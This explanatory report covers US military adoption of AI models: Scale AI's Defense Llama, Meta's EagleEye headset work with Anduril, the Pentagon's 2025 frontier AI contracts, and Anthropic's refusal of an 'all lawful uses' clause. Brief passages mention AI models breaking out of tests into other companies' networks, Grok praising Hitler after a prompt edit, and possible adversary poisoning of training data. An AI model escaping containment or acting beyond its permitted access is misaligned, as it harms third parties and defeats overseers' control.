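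Three weeks later, The Intercept (2024) showed munitions experts an example from Scale AI's website. In the example, a hypothetical user asked which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". The sample answer suggested three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

The experts criticized both the question and the answer. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found technical errors, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States doesn't have. He said advice was "worthless" without knowing more about the building than what it was made of. He also said the question had ruled out the weapons that planners generally use to limit civilian harm. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the model "completely fails" to suggest the right weapon while minimizing civilian deaths. Jessica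 Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, thought consulting the tool this way would bypass strike planners' legal duties.

Scale AI replied that the picture only illustrated that a customised model could respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as output from the deployed product. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". This is a fair answer to the complaint about wrong bombs, because an invented website example is little evidence of how accurate the real model was. DefenseScoop saw the working product answer a similar question that did not specify the aircraft or the type of bomb, and reported that the answer covered relevant factors such as the distance to civilian buildings. But no munitions expert is known to have checked that answer.

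N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, argued that a specialist would not need to ask the chatbot this question and that a non-specialist would be unlikely to notice the errors. Scale AI's reply doesn't address this criticism. Bryant said a team of experts normally plans strikes and converges on a decision. Tadross, by contrast, expected Defense Llama to reduce the number of people at headquarters who gather the data, so that fewer people could decide "quite a bit faster". The people removed might include some who would have caught a mistake.

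Bryant was sure that no American targeting cell was using such a model to choose weapons, and that anyone who proposed it would be "laughed out of the room". He had retired, so this was an informed opinion without inside knowledge. Scale AI would not tell The Intercept whether customers used Defense Llama in the way the example showed.

Scale AI later advertised more uses for its models built on Llama 3. *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a company product page, lists "Target Analysis" alongside operations planning. "Target Analysis" could mean choosing what to attack or working out what an enemy might attack. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Scale AI won the main contract in March 2025 for Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to bring AI agents into military planning. It is unclear whether Thunderforge uses Llama.

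### A headset for soldiers

On 29 May 2025, Meta announced a partnership to make equipment for soldiers with Anduril, the weapons maker that had teamed up with OpenAI on drone defence six months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) described a helmet with virtual and augmented reality, which places computer images over the wearer's view. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, had sold his headset company Oculus to Meta in 2014.

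The companies wanted to give soldiers "enhanced perception" and "intuitive control of autonomous platforms on the battlefield", according to the announcement in COTS Journal's *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military*. In Defence Connect's *Anduril, Meta partner to transform XR for US military*, Luckey says his mission is to "turn warfighters into technomancers". Fortune (2025) reported that the devices, called EagleEye, would have heat sensors to help detect enemies and would let soldiers control drones. They would also connect to Lattice, Anduril's command software.

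Private money funded the work, and the companies promised to save the military billions of dollars by reusing consumer technology. They were seeking a large contract, and Anduril (2025) said it and Meta had submitted a joint proposal for the next stage of Soldier Borne Mission Command, the Army's programme to give infantry a digital display. Anduril had taken over an earlier headset contract in that programme from Microsoft.

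Under the Llama exception, Meta gave others permission to use its models and could say that it was not responsible for the military's choices, but with EagleEye it was helping to design a headset whose purpose included finding enemies and directing drones. When Kaplan described the project that September, he mentioned soldiers' perception and decision-making but not the drones. He also presented the project separately from Llama, so the headset may not run Llama, though Fortune thought the partnership would help Meta sell its models to the Pentagon.

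Anduril displayed EagleEye in Canberra in November 2025, and the head of its Australian business said the US Army would test it in 2026, according to Majumdar, in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that the startup Rivet was promoting a competing product in October 2026, smart glasses through which a soldier would command an AI agent, which would command robots and drones. There is no public record of soldiers using EagleEye in combat.

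### What the military has done with Llama

The best-documented military use of Llama is experimental. Besides the early users of Defense Llama, Kaplan described a pilot with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which handles logistics, to test whether AI and augmented reality could speed up routine repairs, a use close to Clegg's original example of aircraft maintenance. No court record, official statement or sourced news report has tied Llama to a particular military operation, though several have done so with Claude.

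That is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be for another company, because a military unit can run Llama without a contract with Meta and without Meta knowing. The Pentagon's purchasing records are of little help for the same reason. Meta won none of the four contracts that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded in 2025. They went to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered Pentagon staff Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Meta seems to have a smaller direct role than its rivals, but nobody can say how much the military uses its models.

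### Closed models, then open ones again

On 8 April 2026, Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Unlike Llama, Muse Spark was closed, a change that *Life After Llama* called a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. Contractors could keep the Llama models they had, but they could no longer download Meta's best model. In principle, Meta could now monitor military use of its newest model, but it announced no military arrangement for Muse Spark that would have tested this.

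In August, Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Muse Spark's outputs. In an essay, Zuckerberg repeated Clegg's earlier argument that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*). Fortune (2026) also saw a business motive, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Meta would not say whether it would release Muse Spark 1.3 openly.

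On 15 October Meta released the weights of a much larger model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says the model can run on two desktop computers, which would suit a military office that wants to keep its data off the cloud. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agreed that it was the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", but still behind the best Chinese ones. Without it and another new American model, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than anything from the West. China therefore has less reason to build on Meta's models than it had in 2024, and Clegg's worry about Chinese models setting the standard looks much more justified.

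Meta has also changed its licences. *Optime 30B*, by the developer arpecious, reproduces Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, which gives the licence as Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence does not restrict what people use the software for. Under its terms, neither an American contractor nor a Chinese military laboratory needs an exception. Muse Spark Open has a separate Muse Model License. In its announcement, Meta mentions "limited commercial terms" but does not discuss military use.

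## The Pentagon's four frontier AI contracts of 2025

The Pentagon awarded contracts to OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Until then, the military had obtained most of its frontier models through intermediaries such as Microsoft and Palantir. Under the new contracts, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would work directly with the developers.

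### What the Pentagon wanted

CDAO (2025) said that the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) explains that a generative model can plan a holiday and recommend hotels, while an agent can also book the rooms with your credit card. In a military headquarters, an agent connected to the right systems could send an order as well as draft it.

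The military had already tried using AI agents for staff work. According to Breaking Defense, the military severely restricted projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorisation, but did not ban them.

CDAO did not list the mission areas, but its head, Doug Matty, mentioned the "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence, business and information systems. The office also said that combatant commands could already use commercial models through an Army service, and that the Pentagon had embedded models in several of its data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting.

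### How the agreements work

All four contracts are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* defines these as legally binding agreements that pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations of traditional contracts. The Pentagon describes a problem, companies propose solutions, and they negotiate terms to suit the project. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon uses this structure to move faster.

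The purchasing records show some of the rules that the companies avoided. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's entry for OpenAI's award, lists the agreement as exempt from federal cost accounting standards and requiring no subcontracting plan. It also lists significant participation by a "non-traditional" contractor (roughly, one from outside the established defence industry), which is one of the conditions under which US law allows these agreements.

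A prototype agreement can lead to a much larger follow-on production contract. The law allows the Pentagon to award one without a new competition if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded. The database lists all four awards as competed but doesn't give the number of bidders.

### A ceiling of $200 million and a commitment of $2 million

The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement. At the time of OpenAI's award, it had *obligated*, or legally committed, $1,999,998, which was 1 per cent of that limit. By 31 March 2026, it had raised the obligation by one dollar and extended the agreement's end date by a year, to June 2027.

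HigherGov's entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) show the same initial sum. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* names the fourth recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. xAI presumably took its contract through this company, because the amount, month and agreement number all fit. The four initial commitments total just under $8 million, compared with the headline figure of $800 million.

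The entries for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so the total may have risen since. The Pentagon could also have paid for related work through other contracts. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in a one-year deal for training on its AI platform, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the Pentagon had committed under the better-known contract.

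Even the full ceiling would have been small for these companies. Breaking Defense reported that OpenAI had raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025 and had $10 billion in annualised revenue that June. At that rate, OpenAI took in $2 million in less than two hours. The prospect of production work, and of becoming a standard supplier to a department with a budget of about a trillion dollars, therefore explains why the companies wanted the contracts better than the immediate income does.

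### What the companies announced

In its award notice for OpenAI, the Pentagon said the company would address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means running the organisation, including its personnel, purchasing and computer systems. The Pentagon used nearly the same words in its notices for the other three awards. The companies were less direct about warfighting in their own announcements.

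| Company | Uses it announced | Its closest reference to military operations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and acquisitions, cyber defence | "Proactive cyber defense" |
| Anthropic | Prototypes adapted to Pentagon data, countering adversaries' use of AI, exchanging technical insights | "Mission workflows on classified networks", about its existing work with Palantir |
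| Google | AI agents "across enterprise systems", cloud computing | "Mission-critical operations", about its existing customers |
| xAI | Faster public services, scientific research, health care, national security | "Bringing frontier AI to the frontlines" |

OpenAI's announcement differed most from its contract notice. OpenAI (2025) said the pilot would explore how AI could transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations". All its examples came from the enterprise side, unless cyber defence counts as warfighting. OpenAI again chose a health example that few people would object to, as it had in January 2024 when it talked about preventing suicide among veterans.

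OpenAI did not hide the contract's wider scope, since the Pentagon published its notice the same day and Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported both the administrative uses and the wider scope. OpenAI's own post about the contract also offered governments custom models for national security "on a limited basis". The first prototypes may well have been administrative, but someone who read only OpenAI's description of the contract would have taken it for an effort to reduce paperwork.

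OpenAI's one condition was that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. Those policies still prohibited weapons work, but OpenAI could rewrite them, and did so in October 2025.

Anthropic presented its contract as national security work from the start. It said it would find the areas where AI could help the Pentagon most and then build prototypes "fine-tuned" on the department's own data. It also mentioned a new arrangement to give Claude to more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose research includes nuclear deterrence.

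*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, a New York Times explainer from March 2026, reported that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence, separately from Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. This use was consistent with the purpose Anthropic had stated in 2024, which was intelligence analysis.

### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

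On 4 February 2025, five months before the award, Google withdrew its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance. That pledge could have complicated a contract for warfighting prototypes. Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and the senior vice president James Manyika, replaced the company's earlier principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

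The post gave several reasons for the revision. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and bodies such as the G7 had published their own frameworks for it. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI. Hassabis and Manyika thought democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

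They did not mention that the pledge had been removed. When AFP asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred to the same post, Fortune reported.

Two weeks later, three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They pointed out that Google had also dropped its bans on technologies likely to cause overall harm and on those whose purpose violates international law and human rights (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). The senators asked whether Google was already developing AI that could be considered a weapon. They also asked it to consult workers and affected communities before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

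Google kept parts of its old commitments. It still says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it will assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", a test it applied in 2018 to technologies with a material risk of harm.

Google has not replaced its bans on weapons and surveillance, so it now has to weigh such projects case by case and could approve a weapons project if it judged the benefits large enough. The bans had ruled these projects out before anyone knew how much a contract was worth.

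Google also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. This factor helps justify selling the Pentagon the same Gemini model that anyone can use, but it does less to justify the July contract, which paid for prototypes and for refining models to meet military needs.

No public evidence shows that Google dropped the pledge to win this contract, but the reference to national security suggests that Google wanted more work of this kind.

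Google's announcement of the award focused on infrastructure. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, said that the Pentagon might use Google's AI chips, its American data centres and Agentspace, a product that lets an organisation's staff use AI agents. Kelly added that Google had recently won approval to hold secret data on an "air-gapped" appliance, one with no connection to outside networks. Google's isolated cloud already had approval for top secret data. Google therefore had somewhere to run its models on classified material well before it agreed to do so in 2026.

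### xAI enters the market

xAI was the newest of the four companies and had an awkward start. About a week before its award, its chatbot Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's relations with the government were also strained. Fortune (2025) recounts that in June, during a public quarrel over a spending bill, President Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. Those companies had won more than $38 billion in such contracts over the years.

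On the day of the award, xAI (2025) launched Grok for Government, a set of products since renamed xAI for Government. The company promised to make everyday public services more efficient and to help with unsolved problems in science. It also offered engineers with security clearances and custom models for national security, and said its models would soon be available in classified environments. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not mention a usage policy or any other restriction on what the government could do with its models.

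In December 2025 xAI described its purposes more broadly, saying it would supply AI for "critical mission use cases" as well as office work, and bring AI and "real-time insights" directly to "the warfighter". Pentagon users would get live information from X, Musk's social network. xAI planned to reach all three million military and civilian staff, "from the Pentagon to the tactical edge", which includes units in the field.

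This changed xAI's emphasis more than its direction, because the company had advertised classified use and national security models from its first day. Its stated purpose had less room to widen than OpenAI's.

### What the released contracts contain

For a year after the awards, the public knew little about the terms beyond what appeared in the notices and announcements. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon was still "releasing no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI agreements.

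Two months later, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of documents covering all four contracts and their later amendments. It had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The intended applications ranged from warfighting and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. From the beginning, this purpose was much wider than the administrative one OpenAI had described. The later disputes over these contracts were more about moving the models onto classified networks, and which limits would apply there, than about adding new kinds of military task.

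The contracts also involve the companies in much more than delivering software. All four have an information-sharing provision that works in both directions. The Pentagon can give a company:

- datasets for testing how well a model performs military tasks;
- briefings on operational missions and threats, to inform how the company develops and releases its technology;
- its plans for adopting AI in future.

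In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, how other customers use AI and where they expect the technology to go. They also give feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting frontier AI. Their advice is useful because they know the technology well, but it also lets them help shape the Pentagon's plans for buying their products.

Google's additional duties were to brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and to lead several seminars on using AI responsibly.

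Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. The Pentagon hoped these exchanges would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

The provision on briefings is compatible with Anthropic's position that it cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified networks. Before building a prototype, a company can learn what the military needs from a briefing on missions and threats, but the briefing doesn't give it a record of what users later ask the model to do. The company could therefore still be unable to check whether those users follow its rules.

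### Risk forecasting

The contracts also require the companies to forecast the risks of their technology. For example, a company might warn that its next model will be able to break into a certain kind of network without human help, so that the Pentagon has time to prepare. According to the contracts, the forecasts are meant to avoid "strategic surprise" and to reduce the risks of models that the companies expect to release soon.

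Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who had criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest in reporting the risks of their own products. She thought their forecasts so far offered little evidence and stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or "speculative 'existential' risks". She also thought independent assessors would serve the public better.

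She is right about the conflict of interest. A company that says its next model will be dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and a company that finds a fault in its current model may lose sales. But developers are often the only people who have used an unreleased model, so the Pentagon would find it hard to do without their forecasts. It could have independent experts check them, and the provisions The Intercept describes would not prevent that.

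Khlaaf also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to design safeguards, because their models had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests. The incidents are evidence against the developers' ability to contain their models. They also weaken her complaint about science fiction, because a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a stranger's network is an early example of the dangers some of those forecasts describe.

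### What the government redacted

The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the pages it released. Later versions of the contracts list additional "deliverables", or items the company must supply, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public can therefore see that the projects grew, but not what was added. The redactions are heaviest in some of OpenAI's 2026 amendments for classified networks, where they cover an entire section on "System Oversight".

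The documents may not all be final either. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause came from a rejected draft, although the government's lawyer had at first confirmed it as part of the signed contract. The terms on information sharing and risk forecasting are more reliable evidence because they appear in all four companies' contracts and no one is known to have disputed them.

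### Does "autonomous systems" mean weapons?

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept she had concluded from the documents that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of inconsistency for declaring red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems".

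The contract language quoted in the article refers to warfighting, military advantage and intelligence, but not to targeting or killing. Warfighting can include both, and so can the redacted deliverables. Her description is therefore a plausible reading of what the contracts allowed, but the quoted terms do not show that the engineers built such systems.

The argument about red lines depends on what "autonomous systems" means. The military uses the term for far more than weapons, including uncrewed boats that map the seabed and driverless supply trucks. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, uses a separate term, "autonomous weapon system", for a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by its operator. An official who meant only weapons could have used that more exact term.

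The contract also refers to refining models to address challenges *in the area of* autonomous systems, which is not quite an agreement to build them. A language model could write control software for a supply drone, help engineers analyse its test flights or turn a commander's words into instructions for it.

None of this excludes weapons, since the contracts were for warfighting as well as office work, and many of the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles carry weapons or help to find targets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes the 2026 drone-swarm contest, in which OpenAI's part was translating spoken commands. The contest was separate from the 2025 contracts, so it doesn't settle what they meant, but OpenAI's part in it is a realistic example of how a company can contribute to an autonomous weapon without building one.

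Goodfriend's charge of inconsistency therefore goes too far. A company can work on autonomous systems and still refuse to let its models choose and attack targets, as Anthropic said it would. She has a stronger point about how closely the companies and the military worked together. The companies advised on strategy, joined exercises and refined models for military problems, a larger role than their public statements had suggested.

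### Jack Shanahan's questions about testing

Soon after the awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had checked that the models were safe for military use before signing the contracts (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An unnamed defence official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototyping work and follow "risk management practices" throughout, but declined to elaborate.

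Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thought this answer was a missed opportunity. He had been the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon later merged into CDAO. He said the office should have spoken plainly about test and evaluation, the military's formal process for checking whether a system works and is safe. It could have promised to study the companies' own tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. When he ran the centre, he said, he kept sensitive details private but felt he owed the public an explanation of how it tested AI.

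Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon their models' weights. He said this would be "a big deal" because the government could do much more with the weights than with access to the model alone. For example, it could run its own tests on a copy without depending on the company's servers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not reply to questions about the contracts.

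Shanahan was happy for the Pentagon to experiment with the models, but he worried about staff coming to rely on them for intelligence analysis and operational plans. Only some of these uses would be matters of life and death, but he expected "serious consequences" when a model made things up. He also asked what would happen if an adversary such as China had tampered with the training data so that the model gave an analyst the opposite of the right answer. He thought the Pentagon would need both the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests before it could trust a model in operations.

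Khlaaf was harsher in the same article. She said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these awards, and that the department had recently cut its operational testing office in half. She doubted that the four commercial models would meet the usual standards for critical military systems. xAI had caused Grok to praise Hitler by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, which Khlaaf took as evidence of how easily a developer could change a model's behaviour.

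Anthropic defended its record by citing its "rigorous safety testing", rankings that placed Claude among the models hardest to manipulate, and an international certificate for managing AI responsibly. It did not describe any tests for the Pentagon. The rankings are relevant to some of Shanahan's worries. The certificate is weaker evidence because it covers how a company manages AI, not how accurately a model performs a particular military task.

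The Pentagon could fairly answer that prototypes are meant for testing, so it made sense to assess the models during the project rather than before it. Khlaaf argued that experiments carry risks too. If the Pentagon fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, an outsider with access to the model may be able to extract some of that data from its answers. Anthropic's contract involved this kind of fine-tuning, though keeping the resulting model on a closed network would reduce the risk. She also warned that small errors in routine paperwork could build up and eventually affect decisions about the use of force.

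The later court records describe how the Pentagon tests Claude, which is part of what Shanahan had wanted to know, but they do not include the standard a model must meet to pass. That standard became more important as the work moved beyond experiments because, according to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis for the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

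## Anthropic refuses the "all lawful uses" clause

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had been loosening its rules for the military since June 2024, but it refused part of this request. The dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of whether a supplier can stop the permitted uses of its model from widening.

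### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The court did not list the ones Anthropic agreed to remove. The talks never produced a signed contract, so the offer probably never took effect.

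On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into any Department of War contract for AI services. The order appeared in a subsection whose heading included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, an exception for Anthropic would have given every other AI supplier a reason to ask for one too.

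An "all lawful uses" clause lets permitted uses expand without the company's agreement, which a usage policy would require. They expand whenever the law changes to allow more or the government's lawyers interpret it more permissively, and nobody has to amend the contract or tell the company.

Between 4 December and 4 March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged polite emails and draft contract language. They disagreed over roughly two sentences of contract text, and neither gave way.

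### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not good enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A model's errors are more dangerous when nobody is supervising it, and Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough given how grave a mistake could be.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" and that lawmakers did not anticipate the change when they wrote existing law. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, public posts and licence-plate sightings for everyone in a city. In the past, it could not hire enough analysts to read them all, so most residents had some privacy in practice, whatever the law allowed. A model could write a profile of each resident in a few days, and every step might be legal. Amodei also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

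He presented both limits as based on a manufacturer's knowledge of its product. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that they came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

That offer is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military, because a company that helps its customer leave can't control what the customer does next. Anthropic's claim to be giving only technical advice is less convincing for surveillance, because whether the law protects Americans well enough is a political question on which its engineers have no special authority. Anthropic more or less admitted this in court when it said that giving up the limits would contradict its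 "deeply held values".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. The president commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them. If a use of AI is lawful, the Pentagon reasoned, a vendor's terms of service should not forbid it. Otherwise the limits on American military power would depend partly on which company had won the contract.

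The Pentagon also argued that forces that have built a model into their planning can't easily replace it during an operation, so they need to know beforehand that it will work. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. In the earlier example of a drone flying at a base, the operator had at most 100 seconds to decide, which leaves little time for such a call. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic's attempt to be flexible gave the Pentagon its best example of a supplier inserting itself into the chain of command. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself.

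Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes a moderate version of the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that courts can review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology selling to the military while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be certain what they have bought.

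The argument about elected government is persuasive against a company that wants to approve individual missions. It is weaker against a company that declines to sell its product for a particular purpose, since companies often turn down government work and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The problem with the argument about dependence is that permitting more uses in a contract does not make an unreliable model reliable. In the California case, the government also said it worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was its concern, signing the clause would not have removed it.

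NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If so, the two limits would not have restricted anything it planned to do at the time. They would have mattered mainly if its plans changed, as they might under a new government or in a war. Both sides seem to have understood this, which is why neither would concede a point with so little immediate effect.

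### The question about an operation

The Pentagon had one more complaint. After the January raid in Venezuela, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it.

Michael described the incident in two ways. In a memorandum of 2 March, he wrote that "Anthropic leadership questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, and treated this as the final proof of a "hostile posture". In a declaration two weeks later, he wrote that one unnamed executive had questioned the "propriety" of the use in a comment to a software vendor. Anthropic called its inquiry routine.

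Nobody has published the executive's actual words, so outsiders can't say which description is fairer. Michael was not reported to have heard them himself.

Asking its contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how the military was using Claude on a classified network. If the Pentagon treats such a question as evidence of hostility, a supplier can keep its limits on use only if it doesn't ask whether the military is following them.

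### From the ultimatum to the designations

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He would also designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national security grounds.

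Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Invoking the act would have treated Claude as too important to lose, which does not fit well with his other threat, since that would have treated Claude as too dangerous to use.

On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the clause. The next day at 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

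Read literally, Hegseth's last order meant that two of Anthropic's largest shareholders had to choose between the company and the US military. According to the brief Anthropic filed in April, Google and Amazon's cloud business each owned at least 10 per cent of Anthropic's stock, and both companies sell to the Pentagon.

Michael wrote the four-page risk analysis on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to defence contracts.

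It is unclear whether the Pentagon cancelled the contract worth up to $200 million that Anthropic had won in July 2025. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from an online archive of civil rights lawsuits, states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. But government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had suffered little harm, partly because nobody had yet terminated its federal contracts. The court attributed that to its order of 26 March, which had blocked the measures during the case. The contract may therefore have remained formally in force after the working relationship had ended.

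### The California ruling of 27 August

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, sections 3252 and 4713, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The suit in California challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

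The ruling rests mainly on First Amendment retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, until it refused the clause. The argument is reasonable, but the timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or to public criticism, because Amodei announced the refusal and criticised the demand in the same statement.

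Lin had better evidence in what officials wrote. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain.

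Lin also found that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The law addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts. Lin read it as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open disagreement about contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, but Lin thought a law that let officials exclude any supplier they found difficult would have no limits.

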